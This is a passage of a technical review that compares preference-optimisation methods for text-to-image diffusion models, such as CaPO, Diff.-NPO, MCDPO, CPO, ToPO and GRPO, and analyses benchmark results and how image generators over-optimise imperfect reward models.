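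GenEval gives a more independent check because it tests whether images contain the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. CaPO raised SDXL's overall score from 0.55 to 0.59 and SD3-M's from 0.68 to 0.71. SDXL improved most in counting, from 0.39 to 0.48, but neither model improved in positions. Tuned SD3-M, which has 2 billion parameters, scored higher than the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 8 billion and scored 0.69. On T2I-CompBench, a benchmark for prompts that combine several objects or properties, SDXL's colour score rose from 0.592 to 0.646. These results make it unlikely that the gains on the training rewards came only from exploiting those rewards. However, Lee and colleagues did not run DPO or IPO on these benchmarks, so it is unknown how much the graded target contributed.

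### Synthetic pairs against human choices

Lee and colleagues also compared CaPO with Diffusion-DPO trained on human choices. For each of the 58,000 prompts in Pick-a-Pic v2, they generated 16 SDXL images and used PickScore to choose the best and worst. They trained both CaPO and DPO on these pairs. The table gives average scores on PartiPrompts, with PickScore multiplied by 100.

| Training of SDXL | PickScore | MPS | VQAscore | VILA |
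|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO on human choices | 22.71 | 11.59 | 0.834 | 6.049 |
| DPO on synthetic pairs | 22.74 | 11.59 | 0.825 | 6.074 |
| CaPO on synthetic pairs | 22.83 | 11.71 | 0.838 | 6.141 |

DPO on synthetic pairs left VQAscore roughly unchanged at 0.826, whereas training on human choices raised it. PickScore's known tendency to score prettier images above more faithful ones could explain this. CaPO used the same images and reward model but raised VQAscore more than the human choices did, which is some of the best evidence in its favour. Without an IPO run, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the graded target and how much from the squared error.

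Human raters found much smaller improvements than the automatic scorers did. In a study with 200 prompts per comparison and five raters per pair, CaPO beat the untuned SDXL by 54.5% to 45.5%, the untuned SD3-M by 53.5% to 46.5%, and Diffusion-DPO by 52% to 48%. These percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 200, so they are probably majority verdicts on each pair rather than shares of the 1,000 individual votes. In that case, the sampling error is about 3.5 points, and none of the three leads is clearly different from zero. If the raters saw the SDXL model trained on three rewards, their 54.5% compares with win rates of 79% under VILA and 61% under MPS.

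### Preferences that form a cycle

Even perfectly calibrated scores can't represent some preferences. Suppose a third of people rank three images A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

No set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces these votes. Each two-thirds majority requires a score gap of $\log 2$, but the three gaps $r_A-r_B$, $r_B-r_C$ and $r_C-r_A$ always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three images the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

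One could still calculate an average win rate from actual votes. Each image wins two thirds of the votes against one rival and one third against the other, so its average is one half, and CaPO's target for any pair would be zero. That is a reasonable summary, although it hides three clear majorities. But CaPO calculates every comparison from two scores rather than from votes between the images, which brings back the assumption that the general preference was meant to avoid.

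Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, make this objection to most preference methods for diffusion models. They cite older psychological and economic work on cyclic choices but don't measure how common cycles are among generated images. Pick-a-Pic would be poorly suited to measuring this, since most of its pairs have a single vote. When three images are equally good and each pair gets one random vote, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such triples would look cyclic by chance. Many votes on each of the three pairs are needed to show that a cycle is real.

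### A generator that competes with itself

Hu and colleagues propose replacing the search for the highest score with a game. Two copies of the generator produce images for the same prompt, and each is trained to win more often while staying close to the reference model. At a Nash equilibrium, neither copy can improve its result by changing its own behaviour. In the example with three images and no penalty for leaving the reference model, each copy produces A, B and C equally often at equilibrium. This even mixture wins half the time against any opponent, while a generator that always produced A would lose two thirds of the time to one that always produced C.

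Their method, Diffusion Nash Preference Optimization (Diff.-NPO), approaches the equilibrium in small steps. If $p_s$ is the current model, the ideal next model is

$$p_{s+1}(x\mid c)\propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)^{\gamma}\,p_s(x\mid c)^{1-\gamma}\exp\!\big(P(x\succ p_s\mid c)/\eta\big)$$

The last factor favours images with a high win rate against the current model's output. $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between keeping the model close to the reference and keeping it close to its own recent version, and $\eta$ limits the step size. In the first step, when the current model is still the reference model, the update is CaPO's exact solution with $\eta$ in place of $\beta$. After that, Diff.-NPO compares images with the output of the latest model, while CaPO always compares them with the original model's output.

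The practical algorithm gives up the graded part. Hu and colleagues consider the win rates against the current model too difficult to calculate exactly, so they train on a winner and a loser with

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta T\,\omega(\lambda_t)\big[D_\theta-\gamma D_{\mathrm{ref}}-(1-\gamma)D_{\mathrm{prev}}\big]\Big)$$

For each network, $D$ is its denoising error on the loser minus its error on the winner. With $\gamma=1$, the loss is the Diffusion-DPO loss, and with $\gamma=0$, the model is compared only with its previous version. The loss depends on which image won but not on the size of the win.

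The training pairs contain no cycles either. For each prompt from Pick-a-Pic, the current generator makes eight images in ten denoising steps. PickScore, HPS v2, CLIP, the LAION aesthetic score and ImageReward each rank the images, and those with the best and worst average ranks become the winner and loser. Averaging the ranks puts the eight images in a single order, even where majority votes among the five scores would form a cycle. The experiments therefore test self-play on fresh images, but do not show whether modelling cyclic preferences helps.

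The closest comparison is with DPO on fresh images chosen in the same way. These are win rates against the untuned generator, averaged over the five scores:

| Generator | Training | Pick-a-Pic prompts | PartiPrompts | HPS v2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | DPO on fresh images | 74.8% | 71.1% | 75.8% |
| SD 1.5 | Diff.-NPO | 78.5% | 72.6% | 78.9% |
| SDXL | DPO on fresh images | 74.2% | 72.0% | 75.2% |
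| SDXL | Diff.-NPO | 77.7% | 77.0% | 77.3% |

Diff.-NPO leads in all six comparisons, but the same five scores were used to choose the training pairs, so none of them is an off-target metric, and no people judged the images. The PartiPrompts results for SDXL suggest a trade-off. Diff.-NPO raised the win rate on the aesthetic score to 85%, compared with 77% for DPO. But its win rate on CLIP was 45.8%, below both DPO's 47.3% and the 50% that would mean no change, even though CLIP carried a fifth of the weight in choosing every pair.

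The formula offers a simpler explanation for the gains than the game does. At the start of an update, the current and previous models are nearly the same, so the expression inside the sigmoid is about $\gamma v$, where $v$ measures the distance from the reference model as in Diffusion-DPO. With $\gamma=\frac12$, the value used in the main experiments, the gradient weight at $v=3$ is 0.18 instead of 0.05, so the model keeps moving away from the reference after DPO would have slowed down. Hu and colleagues describe the reference model as an anchor against reward hacking, but their best setting halves the weight on distance from it. A DPO run with a smaller $\beta$ or more steps might reach similar scores, and both methods might overfit the five scorers.

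Another of their arguments concerns the squared-error loss and affects how to read the comparison between CaPO and IPO. The squared loss that Hu and colleagues criticise, from a language-model method called INPO, assumes that the labels are random. If people prefer one image with probability $p$, that image should be the labelled winner in a fraction $p$ of cases. With a target of 1 when it wins and −1 when it loses, the average target is

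$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1$$

A near tie then has an average target close to zero, even though every label is binary. But researchers usually label the higher-scoring image the winner every time, which raises the target to 1 for both near ties and clear wins. When Hu and colleagues used the squared loss with these labels, the win rate on CLIP fell from 60.3% to 54.8%.

Lee and colleagues always labelled the best of 16 images the winner when training their IPO baseline, so the labels carried no information about how likely each win was. CaPO avoids this problem by calculating a separate target for each pair. Binary labels might also provide part of CaPO's advantage over IPO if each winner were drawn at random using the reward model's predicted probability. Those probabilities would still have to match people's choices, and CaPO's averaging doesn't provide that calibration.

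## Grading separate attributes instead of overall quality

A calibrated gap measures how much better people find one image, but not in what respect. Suppose the prompt is "a red teapot beside a blue cup", and the winner is a beautiful picture of the teapot alone, while the loser is a dull picture of both objects. On a Bradley-Terry scale, the winner might lead by 2.0 points on looks and trail by 1.5 on fidelity to the prompt, which leaves an overall gap of 0.5. In another pair, the winner might lead by 0.3 on looks and 0.2 on fidelity, which also gives a gap of 0.5. A margin, multiplier, soft label or target based on the overall gap is the same for both pairs, although training on the teapot pair also teaches the generator to leave out objects that the prompt asks for.

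Researchers also use "fine-grained" to describe methods that consider separate aspects of an image, rather than the size of a preference. Some of these methods use no quality gap. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, for instance, replaces one win/loss label with several. *The Preference is in the Details* damages good images along chosen perceptual axes, so the loser's defect is known in advance.

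### A win, loss or tie on each attribute

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, describe each Pick-a-Pic pair by the user's choice and by how the two images compare on the LAION aesthetic score, CLIP, HPS v2 and PickScore. These five results form a list $\gamma$, in which each entry is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a tie. Two scores tie when they fall into the same one of 100 bins. Their method, MCDPO, feeds this list to the network as words alongside the prompt.

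Let $v(a,b\mid\gamma)$ be the scaled difference in implicit reward between images $a$ and $b$ when the tuned network receives $\gamma$. The loss on a pair is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(v(x^w,x^l\mid\gamma)\big)-\log\sigma\big(v(x^l,x^w\mid-\gamma)\big)$$

In the teapot example, the network learns to favour the beautiful picture under "looks: win, fidelity: lose" and the dull one under "looks: lose, fidelity: win". It therefore associates the missing cup with losing on fidelity, not with winning in general. To make a new image, the sampler conditions on a win for every attribute and steers away from the prediction for a loss on every attribute.

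Swapping the two images leaves this loss unchanged, so the user's choice is only one entry among five. In Diffusion-DPO, opposite votes on similar pairs limit $v$. MCDPO removes this limit because opposite votes produce different lists. Under each list the same image is always the right answer, so no finite $v$ minimises the loss on a pair. This probably matters little in the published run on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes about one pass through 180,000 pairs.

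The table gives win rates against untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. Every run used the same amount of data, 18% of Pick-a-Pic v2. ImageReward and MPS are the off-target metrics.

| Training | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, random pairs | 62.6% | 60.4% | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| Diffusion-DPO, only pairs without a conflict | 84.1% | 62.8% | 79.2% | 76.6% |
| Diffusion-DPO, only pairs with a conflict | 57.0% | 56.4% | 56.6% | 61.9% |
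| conditional training, user's choice as the only entry | 79.8% | 46.8% | 75.9% | 73.2% |
| MCDPO, only pairs with a conflict | 83.2% | 56.0% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| MCDPO, random pairs | 91.8% | 57.6% | 82.9% | 76.7% |

MCDPO handles conflicting pairs far better than Diffusion-DPO, but its advantage shrinks when those pairs can be left out of the training set. Diffusion-DPO trained only on conflict-free pairs achieves 82% of MCDPO's gain on ImageReward and nearly all of its gain on MPS, with a higher CLIP win rate. This filtering discards 82% of the dataset, but Pick-a-Pic is large enough to leave sufficient training data.

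When conditioned only on the user's choice, without extra attributes, the method still achieves about two thirds of the ImageReward gain, although its images match their prompts less well as measured by CLIP. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the added network layers, the preliminary fine-tuning or the steering during sampling. In a separate test, raising the steering strength from 1 to 5 increased the average win rate from 74.5% to 79.7%.

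It is also unclear how many of the conflicts are real. The aesthetic score correlates at only 0.01 with users' choices in the training data. Jang and colleagues take this as proof that preference and beauty conflict, but the score may be a poor measure of what Pick-a-Pic users find beautiful. In that case, "aesthetic: win" teaches the network what the scorer rates highly.

People ranked images from five versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 100 prompts. MCDPO had the best average rank, 2.14, against 2.90 for DSPO and 3.28 for Diffusion-DPO. It came first 46.5% of the time. However, the five first-place rates add up to only 79%, and the paper doesn't explain why. The study left out Diffusion-DPO trained on conflict-free pairs, the strongest simple alternative.

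### A tree of merits and faults

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with painting experts to build a much longer list in *Beyond Binary Preference*. Their five-level tree starts from seven dimensions, including composition, colour relations and brushwork, and ends in 246 pairs of positive and negative attributes. A painting can have both kinds at once. For example, a circular composition is a merit, but leaving the circle unbroken is a fault.

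An automated agent used the tree to label 10,277 paintings. Ten people then checked 100 of them and found that 88.7% of the listed attributes were present, with accuracy ranging from 82% for shape and form to 96% for colour. These figures don't account for attributes that the agent missed.

Their method, Complex Preference Optimization (CPO, unrelated to CaPO), needs no pairs of images. An auxiliary diffusion model first learns to denoise the paintings from their descriptions $y$, merits $A^+$ and faults $A^-$. The program then adds noise to a single painting and obtains two predictions from the auxiliary model:

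$$z^w=(1-\kappa)\,\epsilon_{\rm aux}(x_t;A^-)+\kappa\,\epsilon_{\rm aux}(x_t;y,A^+)$$

$$z^l=(1-\kappa)\,\epsilon_{\rm aux}(x_t;\varnothing)+\kappa\,\epsilon_{\rm aux}(x_t;y,A^+,A^-)$$

The constant $\kappa$ is a guidance scale, normally 2, and $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt. These predictions replace the true noise in the Diffusion-DPO loss. The generator receives only the description, so it should learn to produce good images without having positive attributes listed in the prompt.

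Both halves of the comparison use the same noisy painting, so the squared terms cancel and the scaled difference in implicit reward becomes

$$v=2\beta T\,\omega(\lambda_t)\,(z^w-z^l)\cdot(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\rm ref})$$

Training thus moves the generator's prediction in the direction from $z^l$ to $z^w$, even after the prediction has passed $z^w$. Meng and colleagues found this version unstable and attributed this to the losing term, whose gradient grows during training. That growth cancels in the combined loss, so the lack of a target is a more likely cause.

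Their remedy rescales the losing term's gradient to the length of the winning term's. Both gradients then vanish when the prediction reaches $z^w$, which gives the loss a stopping point. Any restraint on over-optimisation comes from this new loss, not from the attributes. In the published runs, the remedy changed the scores very little, with ImageReward rising from 0.926 to 0.931.

The next table shows results for SDXL on painting prompts. The labelling agent counted the faults in 300 images. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

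| Training of SDXL | Faults per image | FID | HPS v2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.84 | 89.5 | 0.265 | 0.518 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.79 | 93.1 | 0.291 | 0.919 |
| one score averaged over seven dimensions | 5.84 | 92.0 | 0.265 | 0.519 |
| a win/loss label for each dimension | 5.27 | 87.4 | 0.292 | 0.930 |
| CPO | 5.18 | 87.4 | 0.304 | 0.931 |

Meng and colleagues conclude that performance improves as feedback becomes more detailed. However, the model tuned on a single averaged score is almost indistinguishable from the untuned model, so that run probably failed to train and can't show that a scalar score is inferior. Training with seven win/loss labels achieves 86% of CPO's reduction in faults and almost all of its gain on ImageReward. The full tree seems to do better on HPS v2, but CPO scored only 0.284 with $\kappa=1.5$ and 0.287 with $\kappa=2.5$, which makes the 0.304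 at $\kappa=2$ look like an outlier.

Ten people with training in art or design compared images for 150 prompts. On the newer generator FLUX, they preferred CPO to Diffusion-DPO 84.1% of the time, even though the two methods' PickScore and ImageReward scores were nearly the same. On SDXL, where both models had extra training against disliked images, they preferred CPO 63.5% of the time. The participants answered one question for each of the seven dimensions used in training. None was about how well the image matched the prompt, so a well-painted image could win on all seven even if it left out an object the prompt included.

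A series of runs with different values of $\kappa$ comes closest to a test for over-optimisation. Raising $\kappa$ from 1 to 3 reduced the faults from 5.26 to 4.87 per image but worsened FID from 86.6 to 90.2. ImageReward and the aesthetic score rose, so the off-target metrics give mixed evidence on whether the images got worse. The fault count is a weak measure because the same agent counted the faults and labelled the training data. The count would also fall if the generator had learned to produce faults that the agent overlooks.

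### Spreading one label unevenly

*ToPO* (token-oriented preference optimization; Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single win/loss label but changes where in the image, and at which denoising steps, it has most effect. If people prefer a picture of a robot because the number on its chest is legible, Diffusion-DPO still spreads the update evenly across the whole image, including the background and the robot's pose. ToPO uses the frozen reference model to estimate which differences between the two images matter, without a reward model or marked-up regions.

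1. The program adds the same noise to both images at four noise levels, and the reference model denoises them. At each location, the program takes the absolute difference between the two squared errors. Errors of 0.1 and 0.4 give 0.3, whichever image won.
2. Averaging these differences over the noise levels gives a map of the image, and averaging them over locations gives a weight for each noise level. The program blends both with fixed default weights.
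3. The network's cross-attention layers link prompt words to image regions. Words linked to regions with large differences get more weight, and the map shifts towards those regions in the preferred image.

With $\delta(s)$ for the implicit reward at location $s$, the scaled difference becomes

$$v=\beta\,w(t)\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}W(s)\big(\delta^w(s)-\delta^l(s)\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of locations, $W$ is the map, and $w(t)$ is the weight of the noise level. The program rescales the map to an average of 1 for every pair, so a near tie gets about as much total weight as a clear win, and ToPO therefore doesn't account for the size of the quality gap between the two images.

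It also doesn't resolve the teapot conflict, because all its weights are positive and every region still pushes the generator towards the overall winner. The program also takes the link between words and regions from the winning image, where the missing cup has no region. In a test with 300 controlled cases, words for colour, shape and texture received 26% to 40% more weight than comparable words. Words for number and position received 6% to 8% less, but this difference could be due to chance.

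The blind study used SDXL, 16 raters and 300 prompts, and allowed ties. The raters chose ToPO over Diffusion-DPO in 63.3% of comparisons for overall preference, 70.7% for visual appeal and 65.3% for faithfulness to the prompt. They chose it over the untuned model in 66.0%, 73.3% and 67.3%, respectively. All six percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 150, so each comparison may have used only half the prompts, with one judgement per prompt. The sampling error would then be about 4 points, and ToPO's leads would still be clear. The automatic aesthetic score did not reflect the difference in visual appeal, at 5.360 for ToPO and 5.365 for Diffusion-DPO.

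The raters did not see a version with even weights, so their choices can't show whether the weighting produced the advantage. The automatic scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 include that control and the shuffle test missing from the work on ArenaPO and CaPO. Training started from a model already fine-tuned on winning images.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore (×100) | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward | CLIP (×100) | GenEval |
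|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 21.18 | 0.2824 | 0.642 | 28.06 | 0.488 |
| even weights | 21.24 | 0.2851 | 0.769 | 28.20 | 0.471 |
| ToPO's weights, shuffled | 21.38 | 0.2899 | 0.741 | 28.18 | 0.493 |
| ToPO | 21.54 | 0.2903 | 0.812 | 28.39 | 0.509 |

Shuffling the weights lowers ImageReward by 0.07 and CLIP by 0.21. Across three ToPO runs with different seeds, the standard deviations were only 0.015 and 0.03, so the placement of the weights probably matters. But the shuffled weights also beat even weights on PickScore, HPS v2.1 and GenEval, which means some of the benefit comes from uneven weighting regardless of placement.

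The paper's larger claim, an average ImageReward gain of 0.56 over Diffusion-DPO in three matched runs, is harder to accept because the baseline probably started from a different model. Diffusion-DPO supposedly began from the same fine-tuned model as ToPO, which scored 0.642, but it finished at 0.250, the same score as the publicly released Diffusion-DPO model. The run with even weights, which is Diffusion-DPO plus one small auxiliary term, reached 0.769. That term can't explain the difference, since removing it from ToPO lowers the score by only 0.005.

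The matched runs on SDXL, where training started from the untuned model, show a smaller gain of 0.10 on ImageReward and an improvement on CLIP, but no improvement on PickScore or the aesthetic score.

ToPO has no separate scorer to exploit, and its training didn't use the evaluation scores. But the runs stop after 500 updates, less than one pass through Pick-a-Pic, so they don't test what happens when training goes on too long.

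### More targets or more checks

A second criterion works as a check when exploiting the first one makes the second one worse. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned a generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps. The CLIP score rose 7.3% while the HPS score fell 2.8%, so adding HPS to the training signal would have opposed at least part of that change.

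MCDPO shows a similar effect during sampling, where each attribute can be switched on separately. Adding the aesthetic attribute to the user's choice and PickScore cut the CLIP win rate from 57.2% to 49.1%. Then adding HPS v2 and CLIP raised the CLIP win rate to 57.6%, while the aesthetic win rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.9%. Jang and colleagues conjecture that attributes also constrain one another during training, so the network can't rely on shortcuts that satisfy only one of them.

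Grading attributes separately doesn't automatically prevent over-optimisation. MCDPO normally sets some entries to "tie" at random to stop easy attributes from dominating. In training runs without this step, the generator over-optimised aesthetics, the easiest attribute, even though all five criteria were still present. The aesthetic win rate rose from 91.8% to 96.0%, while CLIP fell from 57.6% to 49.2% and the off-target ImageReward fell from 83.0% to 79.2%. MPS hardly changed.

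Extra criteria also give little protection when their scorers miss the same defects, as MCDPO's CLIP-based scorers may. In CPO, one agent assigns all the attributes, so a defect it can't detect goes unrecorded in all of them. CaPO's Pareto-frontier selection has the same weakness, because an image that several scorers overrate can still reach the frontier. In reinforcement learning, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that combining several rewards only partly prevents over-optimisation.

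Whether a criterion becomes a new target depends on how it is used in training. CPO rewards the generator for moving away from every listed fault, so each criterion is a target as well as a check. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses its detectors for known exploits only as vetoes. A detected exploit cancels any positive preference reward for that image, but avoiding the exploit earns no extra reward.

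## How image generators exploit graded rewards

ArenaPO, SmPO-Diffusion, RankDPO and CaPO all train on a fixed set of images. In reinforcement learning, the generator trains on the scores its own new images receive, so errors in the reward model can affect which images it generates for scoring next.

### Fixed images and new ones

Suppose a reward model overrates a garish style that appears in one in a thousand of the untuned generator's images. If each update raises the odds of the style by 10%, it appears in about 93% of images after 100 updates. The generator only has to produce the style occasionally and receive a high score for it, without any information about the reward model's mistakes. Some later images will be more garish than any of the early ones, so training can move towards images unlike any that people judged to provide the reward model's training data.

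A style that appears in none of the images in a fixed collection can't earn a score, but errors can still enter through the labels and gaps. A scorer with a slight bias towards strong colours makes the more colourful image the winner in thousands of pairs, and a loss without a stopping point can push the generator to make images more colourful than any in the collection. Lee and colleagues saw a mild form of this when DPO on pairs chosen for attractiveness made SDXL's pictures less faithful to their prompts.

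### Over-optimisation under DPO

*SEE-DPO* (Shekhar, Singh and Zhang, 2025) describes DPO-based methods as highly susceptible to over-optimisation in long training runs and tests three of them on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Diffusion-DPO used about 800,000 human-labelled examples from the first release of Pick-a-Pic. D3PO and SPO used 4,000 prompts and generated their own images during training. D3PO uses PickScore to choose the better of two finished images, and its loss treats every denoising step that led to that image as the better step. SPO avoids that assumption by using a version of PickScore that scores partly denoised images, so it can choose a winner at each step.

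Images got worse only under D3PO and SPO. Under D3PO, the reward kept rising while the images became repetitive, noisy and distorted. Under SPO, the reward stayed low, so the run failed without exploiting its scorer. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that Diffusion-DPO avoided both problems because its dataset was much larger. But it also used human labels and a fixed set of images, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

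The three methods also differed in how varied their images were. For each prompt, the researchers compared a base image with ten others from the same model, using a structural similarity index that is higher when images are more alike. The index was 0.21 for the untuned generator, 0.24 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.42 for D3PO. Loss of variety is a common sign of over-optimisation, because a generator can get a high average reward by repeating one high-scoring picture. SPO scored 0.17, which suggests more variety than the untuned generator, but random distortions can also lower the index.

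Their remedy adds a reward for variety to DPO's original goal:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\Vert p_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\gamma H(p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H$ is large when the generator spreads its probability over many images, and $\gamma$ sets how much this counts. The exact solution becomes

$$p(x_0\mid c)\propto\Big(p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x_0)/\beta}\Big)^{1/(1+\gamma)}$$

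This is DPO's ideal model with every probability raised to the power $1/(1+\gamma)$. With $\gamma=3$, an image that would have been 16 times as likely as another is only twice as likely. The flattening makes it harder for one exploit to dominate the outputs, but it limits good images in the same way. In the loss, the change multiplies the tuned network's part of the denoising comparison by $1+\gamma$ and leaves the reference network's part unchanged. The remedy therefore loosens the tie to the reference model, whereas most remedies for over-optimisation tighten it.

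The table gives results on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts. Lower similarity means more varied images.

| Training of SD 1.5 | PickScore (×100) | HPS v2 | ImageReward | CLIP | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3PO | 20.31 | 0.227 | −0.21 | 0.261 | 0.42 |
| D3PO with entropy | 20.59 | 0.247 | 0.00 | 0.271 | 0.32 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.79 | 0.262 | 0.14 | 0.263 | 0.24 |
| Diffusion-DPO with entropy | 21.01 | 0.273 | 0.33 | 0.266 | 0.21 |
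| SPO | 20.92 | 0.266 | 0.19 | 0.249 | 0.17 |
| SPO with entropy | 21.30 | 0.287 | 0.59 | 0.275 | 0.16 |

Entropy improved every figure in the table, but this is weak evidence about over-optimisation. D3PO learned from PickScore's choices and still has the lowest PickScore of the six, so its run looks more like a failure than a case of exploiting the scorer. Diffusion-DPO, which had shown no sign of exploitation, gained about as much from entropy as D3PO did. Shekhar and colleagues also tuned $\beta$ for their own versions but left the original methods at their default settings, so some of the gain may come from the tuning. In a study with ten participants and 300 prompts, the entropy versions did at least 6% better on diversity but barely better on matching the prompt.

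### Defects that rewards miss

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* gives the fullest description of images that exploit a reward. Its experiments used Janus-Pro, which generates an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, rather than by diffusion. However, the rewards came from outside the generator, and diffusion researchers use several of the same ones.

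The researchers trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

- HPS, the human preference score
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Each reward mainly improved the scores most closely related to it. With HPS as the reward, the aesthetic score rose but the measures of correct composition fell, and the metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. With the detector or ORM, the preference and aesthetic scores fell. PickScore, VQAscore and UnifiedReward (a vision-language model that rates quality and fidelity to the prompt) did not improve consistently under any reward.

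Tuning on HPS produced oversaturated pictures with vivid backgrounds, while tuning on the detector or ORM produced plain scenes centred on the requested objects. All four rewards led to structural defects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To test whether the rewards could detect such defects, the researchers assembled 202 human-annotated image pairs. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had visible artefacts. The table shows which image each scorer rated higher.

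| Scorer | Clean image | Tie | Flawed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| LAION aesthetic | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

The aesthetic score rated the flawed image higher in 58% of pairs, so training on it could make artefacts more common. The detector and ORM tied on most pairs, but when they did separate the images, they were right about three times in four. A tie neither rewards nor penalises an artefact. HPS never tied, but it was wrong on almost half the pairs, which is little better than chance.

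ArtifactReward, in the last row, is the proposed remedy. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B receives an image and a question about unrealistic artefacts, and the score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The researchers used about 200 example images to improve the question, without retraining Qwen. In each round, a program collected the images Qwen had misjudged, used a language model to explain the errors and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best. The final question includes instructions to look for irregular lighting and blending errors and to ignore deliberate artistic effects. ArtifactReward's 80% accuracy may be optimistic if the test pairs overlap with the examples used to write the question.

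The researchers then added ArtifactReward to each training run. These are realism ratings by GPT-4o on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge:

| Training reward | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
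| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in all eight comparisons but usually lowered the aesthetic rating somewhat. However, GPT-4o rated the 1B model's images as more realistic after training on any of the rewards, even without ArtifactReward. Either those images improved overall despite their defects, or GPT-4o missed many of the defects. The expected drop in realism was clear only for the 7B model, after training on HPS or the detector. ArtifactReward also raised the faithfulness score in all eight comparisons on EvalAlign, which uses a vision-language model as the judge, and the perceived-quality score in seven of the eight on LLM4LLM, which uses two fine-tuned language models. Human annotators judged the 202 diagnostic pairs but not the final images, so the evidence that ArtifactReward improves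 training comes entirely from automatic judges.

An artefact detector would also miss exploits that produce well-made pictures. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found two of these with DiNa-LRM, a reward model they built from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. DiNa-LRM scores the generator's compressed images directly, so they don't need to be decoded into pixels. PickScore, which the researchers used as an off-target metric, rose with the reward early in training. In long runs, it levelled off or fell, and the generator began to add people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any. The generator also drifted towards anime and illustration when the prompt didn't specify a realistic style.

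Asking about the prompt's contents could reveal the unrequested people. The drift in style is harder to penalise because an illustration is an acceptable response to a prompt that doesn't mention style, and the drift is visible only across many images.

### How normalisation enlarges small differences

Much recent work on image generators uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came from language models. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images, and a reward model scores them. The training program converts each score into an advantage:

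$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

An update then makes the denoising steps behind images with positive advantages more likely and those behind images with negative advantages less likely. Each update can change each probability only by a limited amount, and researchers often add a KL penalty. The newest generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction between noise and image and the sampler normally follows it without randomness. GRPO needs varied attempts, so the program adds fresh noise during sampling.

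Suppose four images score 3.50, 3.51, 3.52 and 3.53. Their mean is 3.515 and their standard deviation is 0.011, so GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the same advantages. GRPO therefore starts with graded scores but discards the overall size of their differences, which would identify a near tie.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of over-optimisation. In their experiments, training on HPS v2 led to oversaturated images. With UnifiedReward, the score rose steadily while the images turned unnaturally dark.

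Their derivation overstates the effect, though. They show that the gradient contains the factor $1/\operatorname{std}(r)$ and conclude that groups with tightly clustered scores produce very large updates. But the deviations $r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)$ shrink along with the standard deviation, so the average squared advantage in a group is always 1. A group of near ties therefore gets about the same weight as a group with large differences. This is still a problem, because near ties should produce smaller updates.

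Small differences in score can be mostly noise, as measurements by Liu and colleagues show. DiNa-LRM adds random noise to an image before scoring it, so the score varies between repeats. At the standard noise level, repeated scores of one image had a standard deviation of about 0.15. That hardly matters for typical pairs in HPD v3, whose scores differ by 0.93 on average, and the order of two images changed in only about 2% of repeats. Images made by one generator from one prompt are often much more alike. If the real differences between their scores are well below 0.15, the advantages mostly reflect the random noise.

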